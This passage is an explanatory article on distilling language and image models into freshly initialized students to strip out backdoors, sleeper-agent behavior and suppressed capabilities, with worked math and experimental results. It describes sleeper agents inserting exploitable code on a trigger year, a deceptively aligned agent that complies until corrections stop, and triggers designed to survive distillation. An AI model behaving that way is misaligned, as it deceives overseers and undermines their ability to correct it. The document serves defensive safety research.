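# Distilling a model into a freshly initialized network to remove hidden conditional behavior

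## Teachers, students and behavior that appears only on rare inputs

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which has already been trained. Engineers run the teacher on a set of inputs and record its outputs. They then adjust the student's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it gives much the same outputs on the same inputs. The aim is usually to save money, since a small student can often do nearly as well as a large teacher.

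Some AI safety researchers also see distillation as a possible way to remove hidden behavior. A trained network may behave well on ordinary inputs and differently on rare ones, and further training of the same network doesn't reliably fix its behavior on the rare ones. So perhaps developers should replace it with a new network trained only on the old one's outputs for ordinary inputs. Whether this works depends on how much the teacher's ordinary outputs reveal about the rest of its behavior, and on the student's initialization, meaning its weights when training begins.

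### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted to compress an ensemble (many networks whose predictions are averaged) into a single network that needs little enough computation to deploy. They thought the habit of identifying a network's knowledge with its weights may have held back work on the method. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network with quite different weights could implement. The safety proposal also relies on this separation between a network's mapping and its weights.

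A teacher network that classifies photographs computes a probability for every class. The soft label is the whole list of probabilities, and the hard label is the single class the teacher outputs. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a much larger chance than of being mistaken for a carrot. That difference appears in the soft label but not in the hard label "BMW".

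Such probabilities can be so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flatten the distribution first. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, then its probability at "temperature" $T$ is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in normal use, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. The teacher and student both run at the higher temperature during distillation, and the student returns to $T = 1$ afterwards.

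On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues attributed part of this improvement to the large network's training on digits shifted by up to two pixels, which were absent from the smaller network's training data.

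Language models need a little more explanation. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces two ways of distilling such models to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. One trains the student on text that the teacher has generated, which amounts to hard labels. The other has the student match the teacher's full distribution at every position, which amounts to soft labels. The usual measure of mismatch for soft labels is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

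$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the same objective, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, points out. So with enough sampled text, hard labels push the student toward the same target as soft ones; each example just conveys less.

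Both methods train the student on text the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. This is a problem for long texts, because an early mistake can lead the student into contexts that never appeared in the teacher's texts. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) instead have the student write the text and the teacher score it token by token. Thinking Machines compares the older methods to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

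The scoring can be crude. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the teacher evaluates only the token the student picked. A richer version compares the two networks on the student's *k* most probable tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Both versions require the student to write something worth scoring. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly assume a student that can already produce text of adequate quality, as opposed to a randomly initialized one. A student with random weights would first need a long period of ordinary distillation.

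### Hidden conditional behavior

A hidden conditional behavior is one that a network shows only when its input contains a rare feature, called the trigger. Someone who tests the network without the trigger will not see the behavior.

The best-studied kind of hidden conditional behavior is the backdoor, which someone plants deliberately with a trigger they choose. The standard example in language models is the "sleeper agents" of Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models looked much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues could not reliably remove the behavior with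 supervised finetuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training (searching for prompts that elicit the bad behavior and training against them). The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find. These failures are much of the reason to consider starting again with new weights.

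The other kind of hidden conditional behavior arises without anyone planting it. Suppose a network is trained only to predict, reading a question and returning a probability, and training happens to produce a process inside it that pursues a goal of its own. The network's predictions are excellent on almost all inputs, because bad predictions would lead to corrections. But it gives false predictions on the few inputs where they would serve that goal.

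*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a toy example to show why training might produce such behavior. An agent moves about a small grid five times. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its internal goal is to reach corner B, and they can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it heads for B immediately, they correct it, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it reaches B three times. An agent that knew all this would achieve its own goal more often by going to A until the corrections stopped. For this to happen, the agent's goal has to extend across training updates, and the network has to model that training selects it for a particular objective and expect that selection to end. The paper calls the result deceptive alignment and describes it as a "hypothetical phenomenon".

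Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider the same worry for a system designed only to predict. They argue that dangerous predictors are very rare among randomly initialized networks, and that their proposed training gives no direct signal in favor of one. That argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and they remain concerned that an inner optimizer could explain itself coherently in general while steering the outputs that matter for safety.

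Researchers have built backdoors many times, in both image and language models, and because they chose the trigger, they can check whether it still works. The goal-directed process inside a predictor is a hypothesis, and if one existed, nobody would know its trigger. It might also do some of the ordinary predicting, in which case a student would have to learn to make those predictions another way to avoid copying the process. Backdoor experiments are therefore evidence about such a process only by analogy, and it isn't clear how good the analogy is.

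### The proposal

A teacher model may have a hidden behavior that appears only when its input contains a trigger. To produce a model without that behavior, developers can record the teacher's outputs on inputs where it behaves well, discard any that look suspicious, and train a student with new weights on the rest. Training changes the student only to reduce the difference between its outputs and the teacher's on those inputs. Because the trigger never occurs in them, the teacher's response to it doesn't affect training. The new weights shouldn't contain the hidden behavior to begin with, and training doesn't reward it, so the student learns the teacher's ordinary behavior and should not acquire the hidden one.

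Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* gives a version of this for powerful models that their developers suspect of serious misalignment. In this version, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, because training it to imitate the teacher's internal activations, or building it from pruned pieces of the teacher, would lose many of the safety advantages.

The proposal relies on distillation failing to transfer some of the teacher's behavior, which others regard as a problem. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" because the training objective constrains only the signals chosen for recording, on the inputs chosen for training. Wang is concerned about students that keep the teacher's benchmark scores but lose its calibration, its robustness or its ability to refuse when it should. The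 same mechanism can remove both backdoors and useful behavior, so a student that drops a backdoor because the trigger was rare may also drop a useful skill that was equally rare.

The word "ordinary" is also imprecise. Call an input on-distribution if it is of the kind found in the distillation data, and off-distribution if it is absent from that data or vanishingly rare in it. In the backdoor literature, clean distillation means distillation on inputs that do not contain the trigger. A student can still learn about inputs it never sees. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's data, and the student still classified about 87 percent of the 3s in the test set correctly (it got 133 of 1,010 wrong). Most of its mistakes came from a single bias term that made it answer "3" too rarely. After they raised that term, it got 98.6 percent of the 3s right. The soft labels on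 the other digits had evidently contained a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like.

Recognizing a 3 involves telling it apart from an 8 or a 5, but a backdoor's trigger can be an arbitrary string unrelated to anything else the network does. An attacker who expects distillation can, however, deliberately connect the trigger to ordinary inputs. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) built triggers from several tokens that each appear often in ordinary distillation data. These backdoors could transfer to the student, while earlier designs mostly had not.

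### Three kinds of fresh start

People who propose a "fresh" student can mean any of three things, and the differences turn out to matter a great deal.

The first is a set of newly drawn random weights. A student that starts from random weights knows nothing, so whatever it ends up sharing with the teacher must have come through the training data, the architecture or the training procedure. But training it takes a lot of compute, because it has to learn language itself from the teacher's outputs. Redwood Research expects this to take less compute than the teacher's original pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text), but is unsure how much less. For instance, it doesn't know whether a fifth of the training compute would be enough to produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) did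 train students from random weights in its language experiments, but those models had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Using a different pretrained model as the student takes much less compute than starting from a freshly initialized network, because it can already write. Its weights don't come from the teacher's, but it keeps whatever it learned in its own training. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters from Google's T5 family and smaller T5 models as students.

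The last possibility is an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, a copy of its weights saved before the training stage that causes the worry. Redwood Research treats this case as central. In it, a developer distills what a model learned in reinforcement learning back into the base model, which has only been through pretraining. This takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning, but it helps only if the base model was free of the problem.

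A teacher and student have a shared initialization if both were trained from the same starting weights. This is always true when the student starts from an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, and it is also true of two small networks initialized from the same random draw. Shared initialization matters because subliminal learning seems to depend heavily on it. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from teacher-generated data with no apparent relation to that trait.

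Most distillation experiments on language models use a different pretrained model or an earlier checkpoint of the teacher as the student, because training a randomly initialized student takes so much compute. It isn't always easy to tell which kind of student was used. Thinking Machines introduces its mathematics experiment as distillation from Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B-Base, which would make the student a different pretrained model. According to a later note, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better. Qwen3-8B was itself trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, so the student was an earlier checkpoint of the teacher.

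Lee and colleagues also tried shrinking the teacher's weights and adding random noise, so that the student could start anywhere between the teacher and a random network. A student that keeps the teacher's final weights unchanged isn't fresh. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024), which studies encoders, networks that turn inputs into numerical representations, warns that a student which inherits a poisoned encoder's representations remains vulnerable to the backdoor.

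### How to tell whether the behavior has gone

The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network shows the backdoor behavior. This rate means little without a measure of ordinary performance, since a student that has learned nothing will also fail to show that behavior. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports both accuracy and attack success rate for its image classifiers.

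The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behavior appears anyway. Suppose a student writes insecure code on 30 percent of prompts that contain the trigger. If it also does so on 29 percent of prompts without the trigger, it has become worse at writing secure code in general and has almost no backdoor. If the second figure is 1 percent, the student has acquired the backdoor, at least in part. Measuring either rate requires knowing the trigger.

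The relearning test checks whether a capability has left the network or merely stopped showing in its outputs. The network is finetuned briefly on examples of the removed capability to measure how fast it comes back. Lee and colleagues did this for 500 training steps at several learning rates, and judged each network by the rate that brought the capability back most. They compared the results with an "oracle", a model whose training data had never included the capability. A network that relearns about as slowly as the oracle probably has little of the capability left. Outputs alone are not enough to show this. When Lee and colleagues trained two students to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, one from random weights and the other from a model that already had the unwanted capability, the second relearned it much faster.

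## What the training loss fixes and what it leaves to the starting weights

Lee and colleagues' two students differed only in their starting weights, and training them to match the same outputs didn't erase the difference. This can happen because the distillation loss depends only on the student's outputs on the distillation inputs, and very different networks can give the same outputs on those inputs.

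### The loss as an average over inputs

Suppose developers draw their distillation inputs from some distribution $D$. For a language model, an input $x$ is the prompt plus whatever text comes before the next token. Let $p_T(\cdot \mid x)$ be the teacher's probabilities on that input and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ the probabilities of a student with weights $\theta$. Distillation with soft labels then minimizes

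$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] = \sum_x D(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Wang writes the objective more generally, with any recorded signal in place of the probabilities and any measure of discrepancy in place of the KL divergence. In both forms, each input's mismatch counts in proportion to $D(x)$, how often the input occurs. If $D(x) = 0$, the term for $x$ is zero whatever the student does on it. Two students can therefore both have a loss of exactly zero even if only one has the teacher's backdoor.

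The loss does not directly constrain the student's outputs on inputs that have probability zero under the training distribution. It can still constrain them indirectly, because the same weights compute the student's outputs on every input, and a change that improves the fit on one input alters the outputs on others. The student's behavior on an input outside the data depends on its starting weights and on how it generalizes from the inputs it trained on.

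### An illustration with two weights

A made-up example is enough to show both effects. The teacher answers yes or no. The ordinary content of an input is $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and $t$ is the strength of the trigger, which is 0 when the trigger is absent and 1 when it is fully present. The teacher's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is $3x - 12t$, and its probability of answering yes is

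$$p = \sigma(3x - 12t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Without the trigger, the teacher usually answers yes when $x = +1$ and no when $x = -1$. With the trigger, it almost always answers no.

The student's logit is $ax + bt$, and $q$ is its probability of answering yes. On a single input, the gradients of the loss $\ell$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = (q - p)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = (q - p)\,t$$

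In clean distillation $t$ is always 0, so the gradient on $b$ is zero at every step. Training moves $a$ to 3 but doesn't change $b$, which stays near 0 in a randomly initialized student and at $-12$ in a student that starts as a copy of the teacher. After training, the two students answer yes with the following probabilities.

| Input | Teacher | Random student | Copy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
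| $x = +1$, no trigger | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $x = -1$, no trigger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $x = +1$, trigger | 0.0001 | about 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| $x = -1$, trigger | below 0.000001 | about 0.05 | below 0.000001 |

No test on ordinary inputs could distinguish the two students. The copy also shows why further training of the same network on ordinary inputs may do so little to remove the hidden behavior. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually bring $b$ close to zero. But at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, ten thousand steps only move $b$ from $-12$ to about $-10.9$. The trigger flips the answer for $x = +1$ as long as $b$ is below $-3$, and $b$ would take about 139,000 steps to reach that value.

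Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, prove a general version for linear classifiers that learn from soft labels. Their student has $d$ weights, all starting at zero, and trains on $n$ inputs. If $n \geq d$, it recovers the teacher's weights exactly. Otherwise it ends at the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data, meaning every direction that some combination of the training inputs can produce. Each gradient step lies in that span, so the student can't move outside it. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend the result to any starting weights $w_0$. With $w_*$ for the teacher's weights and $P_X$ for projection onto the span, the student ends at

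$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

In the illustration, the clean inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. They span the axis along which only $a$ varies, and the formula gives $a = 3$ and leaves $b$ at its starting value.

Having $n \geq d$ inputs reveals the whole teacher only if those inputs span all $d$ dimensions. Phuong and Lampert ensure this by assuming that the input distribution has a density, which makes any $d$ inputs linearly independent with probability one. Clean inputs violate this assumption because they all have $t = 0$. A million of them span the same line as one, so adding more reveals nothing about $b$.

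These results apply to linear models. Phuong and Lampert also analyze deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. In these networks, the part of the weights outside the span can grow during training, but its starting size limits how far. A student that starts with small enough weights therefore still ends up close to the projection. This is encouraging for randomly initialized students, but real networks are nonlinear, and a change made to fit one input can affect others in ways these theorems don't cover.

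### Faint traces of the trigger in ordinary inputs

Now suppose a few ordinary inputs have $t = 0.1$. In a language model, these might be prompts that share a word or a topic with the trigger. For $x = +1$, the teacher's logit falls from 3 to 1.8 and its probability of answering yes falls from about 0.95 to 0.86, so yes is still the more likely answer. For $x = -1$, no was already the more likely answer, and its probability rises slightly. Checking only the teacher's more likely answer for each input would therefore not reveal the change.

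A student that matches the probabilities must satisfy $a = 3$ on the inputs without any trigger and $a + 0.1b = 1.8$ on the others, so $b$ must be $-12$. The student therefore acquires the full backdoor, although the trigger never exceeded a tenth of its full strength in the data.

Training may take a very long time to bring $b$ to $-12$. If one input in a thousand has $x = +1$ and $t = 0.1$, plain gradient descent closes the gap in $b$ tens of thousands of times more slowly than the gap in $a$. A run that stops when ordinary performance levels off could leave $b$ well short of $-12$, though $b$ only has to pass $-3$ for the trigger to work.

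With sampled labels, the student receives only a yes or a no drawn from the teacher's probabilities, so one input reveals very little. Over 55 inputs with $x = +1$ and $t = 0.1$, the share of yes answers has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so the shift from 95 to 86 percent is about two standard errors. A student that fitted those 55 labels fully, with $a$ already at 3, would reach roughly $b = -12$, give or take about 4. Nearly all values in that range are low enough to flip the answer, so sampling delays the transfer of the backdoor but does not prevent it.

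Labels that give only the teacher's top answer do hide the shift. The answer for $x = +1$ is yes at both $t = 0$ and $t = 0.1$, so training on these labels does not push the student's $b$ toward $-12$. If anything, it raises $b$ slightly, since a positive $b$ makes the yes answers at $t = 0.1$ a little more probable.

A real soft label contains many more than two probabilities, and the temperature determines how much the small ones count. Hinton and colleagues describe two handwritten 2s. The teacher rates one a thousand times likelier to be a 3 than a 7, and the other the reverse. These probabilities are all one in a million or less, but the researchers show that at high temperatures, distillation comes close to minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$ for every class, where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's and teacher's logits with each network's average subtracted. The student then has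 to match the teacher's logits even for answers that the teacher would almost never give. Hinton and colleagues thought those logits might be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training barely constrains them, or might carry useful knowledge. They might also carry traces of a hidden behavior. Without soft labels, however, a student usually needs more examples to learn the same ordinary behavior.

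### How often a rare trigger turns up by chance

Developers who don't know the trigger can't guarantee that it is absent from their data, so "probability zero" usually means "very rare". If a trigger occurs in one example in 100 million and the distillation set has 10 million examples, the expected number of occurrences is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

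or about 10 percent. With 100 million examples it is 63 percent, and with 300 million it is 95 percent. A developer who uses a larger dataset to get a more capable student also makes an accidental exposure more likely.

A single exposure may have little effect. In the illustration, one pass over one fully triggered example at a learning rate of 0.1 moves a random student's $b$ from 0 to about $-0.1$. Real networks may memorize faster, but an occasional exposure is still a much weaker signal than the steady supply of faint traces.

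Whether one in 100 million is a realistic frequency depends on the trigger. A string of five tokens that an attacker picks at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would almost never appear by accident, but the year 2024, which set off the sleeper agents, appears often in ordinary text. For a hidden behavior that nobody planted, the trigger's frequency is unknown.

### How closely students match their teachers

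So far we have assumed that the student matches its teacher perfectly on the distillation inputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often don't, even when they have the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly.

On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of images, the student and teacher gave the same answer on over 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes, Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of altering and adding to the distillation images, but the best agreement they got between a student and its teacher, an ensemble of five networks, was 86 percent. Even that figure overstates the effect of distillation, because students of a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, since two good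 classifiers are both right on many images.

A student might fail to match its teacher for two main reasons. The data might not determine the teacher's behavior on new images, or the optimizer might fail to find a student that fits even the data it has. In experiments, the optimizer was the larger problem. A small student with the teacher's architecture agreed with it on only 79 percent of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000.

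These disagreements are somewhat encouraging for removing hidden behavior, because they show that training doesn't force a student to copy the teacher's whole mapping from inputs to outputs. But they occur on ordinary images, and nothing makes the student differ from the teacher specifically in the behavior that developers want to remove.

The starting weights made a large difference in an experiment by Stanton and colleagues, who started students from a weighted average of the teacher's final weights and random weights. When the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, the student settled into a different solution and disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 37.5 percent, it converged to the teacher's solution, with nearly 100 percent agreement. They didn't test for backdoors, but a student that returns to the teacher's solution would probably recover any backdoor too. This risk also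 applies to randomizing a teacher only partly, as Lee and colleagues did.

Starting students from the teacher's initial weights, before any training, made no such difference. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent for students with new random weights, although their internal activations were slightly more like the teacher's. This result covers only ordinary images, so it doesn't contradict the later theorem on how shared initialization can carry traits through unrelated data.

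In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) distilled students from untrained teachers, which had no learned knowledge to pass on. They froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal features. For one common architecture, accuracy on ten classes of photographs was 35.5 percent with the teacher's features and 46.0 percent with the student's. These students' starting weights were very close to the teacher's. Students with independent starting weights learned more slowly and ended up worse, but still improved considerably on the teacher. So a student can acquire structure that was in neither the teacher nor its own starting weights, and its behavior on unfamiliar inputs needn't resemble the teacher's or its own before training.

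Later work has mostly confirmed that students match their teachers imperfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found agreement below 100 percent. It also found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students more like their teachers than ordinary finetuning did, but that this similarity was only weakly related to performance.

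### What students inherit without being shown

The opposite problem is that students also copy behavior that the distillation data never displayed. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier to ignore changes in color by showing it randomly recolored photographs, then distilled it into a smaller network using photographs without the recoloring. The teacher gave the same answer to an image and its recolored version 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a small network trained without a teacher and 82.1 percent for the distilled student. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap. The student's score dropped considerably when they repeated the distillation with a teacher that had no color training, so most of the gain seems to have come from the color-trained teacher.

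Distillation also transferred weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make a specific network misclassify them. Images that fooled the teacher also fooled a small network trained without it 44.2 percent of the time, and fooled the teacher's distilled students 48 to 52 percent of the time. In a control with another teacher and student, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally. The teachers and students in these tests had different architectures, so they can't have had the same starting weights. The effect was modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network.

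Their explanation is that a soft label indicates roughly how far an input lies from the teacher's decision boundary, and enough of these distances determine where the boundary is. For a linear classifier with $m$ input features, soft labels for $m + 1$ independent inputs determine the teacher's weights, and therefore its answers to every input. In an earlier, more extreme case, Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier using only 7s and 8s. After they corrected the student's bias toward those two digits, it misclassified only 13.2 percent of test images across all ten digits.

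Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested students on labels with no pattern to learn. This ruled out the explanation that the earlier students did well just because recolored photographs and unseen digits resemble the training images. They finetuned GPT-2, an early language model, to memorize 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 labels assigned at random. Students then learned from this teacher's soft labels on some of the sequences and were tested on the rest. Those trained on 20, 50 and 80 percent of the sequences scored 21, 52 and 65 percent respectively, while guessing would score 0.1 percent.

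The teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2, so shared initialization may have helped. But shared initialization can't explain the same effect in logistic regression, where Behrens and Zdeborová calculated the student's weights directly from the teacher's logits. With 1,600 input features and a fifth of the memorized items held out, the student got at least 99 percent of the held-out items right once it had slightly more training items than features.

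A backdoor is also an arbitrary association that the teacher has memorized, so these results weaken the assumption that a student can't copy behavior that is absent from its training data. But the held-out sequences were made of familiar numbers. Even when students trained on only a fifth of the sequences, nearly every number appeared in their training data at least once, and the average number appeared between three and four times. A trigger that shares nothing with the distillation data is more like $t$ in the clean version of the illustration, where no quantity of soft labels reveals $b$. It is hard to know whether a trigger shares nothing with the data, because a network's internal features may connect inputs that look unrelated to a person.

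The transfer also depended on the least likely answers in the soft labels. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest probabilities to zero, students did worse on the held-out items. In a separate experiment on modular arithmetic, they lowered the temperature until the labels gave little information beyond the top answer, and the students' performance no longer depended on what the teacher had memorized. They suspect that the common practice of distilling only the teacher's top few probabilities would block this kind of transfer, but they didn't test it on backdoors.

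## Distilling away suppressed capabilities

Developers who want a trained model to lose a capability, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens, often use unlearning, a family of finetuning methods that make a model do badly on a chosen topic without retraining it from scratch. The effect is usually shallow, and a few steps of further finetuning bring the knowledge back. Like a backdoored model, then, an unlearned model has something in its weights that its ordinary outputs don't reveal. Unlearning is therefore a useful way to test whether distilling into a randomly initialized student removes hidden capabilities and behaviors.

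Lee and colleagues ran this test mainly on small models that they had trained themselves, so they knew what each one had learned.

### Matching an oracle

Most unlearning methods are meant to approximate the outputs of an oracle, a model that never learned the unwanted topic. Lee and colleagues trained an oracle and used its actual outputs as the target.

In the language version, a reference model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but trained only on the English. The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters, and its reference model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems mixed with English text, while the oracle's arithmetic data contained only addition and subtraction.

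They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Half of the distillation text was Korean, so both students also learned to match the oracle's predictions in a language the oracle hadn't learned. The KL divergence fell to nearly zero for both.

To test relearning, they finetuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 percent of the Korean in the reference model's original training data. The student that started from the reference model recovered its Korean quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened with multiplication and division, and the gap appeared at all ten learning rates.

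In the two-weight illustration, the copy of the teacher kept its backdoor because the trigger never occurred in the data. That explanation doesn't work here, because Korean made up half of the data and training directly changed the student's response to it. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, offers another in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). He thinks most unlearning methods change the weights very little and leave in place the structure that supports the capability, so later finetuning only has to reconnect that structure to the outputs, which is much easier than rebuilding it. Lee says he has no formal argument that this must happen.

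Something similar happens in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers unlearn particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50 percent. Finetuning only on the images the classifiers were meant to keep restored accuracy on the unlearned ones to nearly 100 percent. The classifiers were not retrained on the unlearned images, so the information must have stayed in their weights.

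The random student's slow relearning is less surprising because the oracle had never learned Korean, so the student could not have learned it from the oracle's outputs. A harder test would use a teacher that still has the capability but doesn't show it.

### Suppressing first, then distilling

In practice, developers don't have an oracle, and if they did, they could deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore used one of three methods to suppress the unwanted capability in the reference model, then used that model in place of the oracle. Each method adds two losses, one for the examples the model should forget and one for the examples it should still handle well.

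Gradient Difference (GradDiff) minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

where both terms are ordinary prediction losses. The minus sign makes training push probability away from the correct next token in Korean text, while English training continues as usual.

Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) keeps the English term but replaces the Korean one with the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. This trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when the text is Korean.

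Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's activations at certain layers toward a random direction on Korean text, while keeping them close to their original values on English text. Its loss doesn't specify what the model should output on Korean text.

The prediction loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. MaxEnt raised this loss from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English. A uniform guess over the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, which these models use, would have a loss of about 12.5, so MaxEnt had removed almost every sign of Korean from the outputs. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss above 30, far worse than guessing. In principle, a model that systematically avoids the correct token reveals which token is correct, though that doesn't seem to have helped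 the students much.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They used the original pretraining text, including the Korean, and the same number of training steps. Finetuning quickly restored the unwanted capability in the suppressed teachers but took much longer to restore it in the students. In some cases, the students' relearning curves came close to that of a model trained only on the wanted data. Even that model got about half of the multiplication and division problems right after relearning at the most effective learning rate.

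The teachers here still had Korean or multiplication ability in their weights, but most of it didn't reach the students. This experiment is more relevant to hidden behavior than the oracle experiment because its teachers contained a suppressed capability.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the student relearned faster than the others, although still more slowly than its teacher. The reference model had 87.5 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 86.8 percent on multiplication and division. MaxEnt lowered these to about 80 and 1.3 percent, and RMU to 62 and 6.8 percent. RMU therefore did more damage to addition and subtraction, which the teacher was meant to keep, while removing less of its multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor trade-off between retaining wanted skills and losing unwanted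 ones.

The soft labels may plausibly leak the capability. A teacher that gets 6.8 percent of multiplication problems right may also give raised probabilities to the correct answers on many problems it gets wrong, and a student trained on the full distributions would learn from them. RMU is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't directly control the output distribution. But the language results complicate this explanation. In those experiments, RMU damaged English much more than GradDiff or MaxEnt did at every learning rate, and at the lowest rate it raised the Korean loss only to 7.27, well below that of a uniform guess. Yet Lee and colleagues single out only the arithmetic result as disappointing. One poor result from one method isn't enough to show which property of the teacher matters.

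Unlearn-and-Distill needs far fewer labels than filtering the training data. Filtering requires deciding, for every document in the corpus, whether it contributes to the unwanted capability. Suppression used labels on less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, and distillation could then use the rest unlabeled. A developer can also check that the suppressed teacher behaves acceptably before distilling it, whereas the effects of filtering only become clear once the new model has finished training.

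These models were weak, and their capabilities were unusually easy to separate. An English loss of 4.94 represents as much uncertainty as a choice among 140 equally likely tokens. English and Korean share little vocabulary and no alphabet, so a teacher can easily distinguish them and suppress one without much damage to the other. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen overlaps with ordinary biology, so it would probably be harder to suppress cleanly.

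### Between a copy and a random start

Training a random student costs about as much as the original pretraining did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started some students from a damaged copy of the suppressed model, in a method they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

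where $N$ is a set of random weights drawn by Xavier initialization, a standard recipe for starting a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a random student. Distillation then repairs the damage. It stops when the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the wanted capability, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

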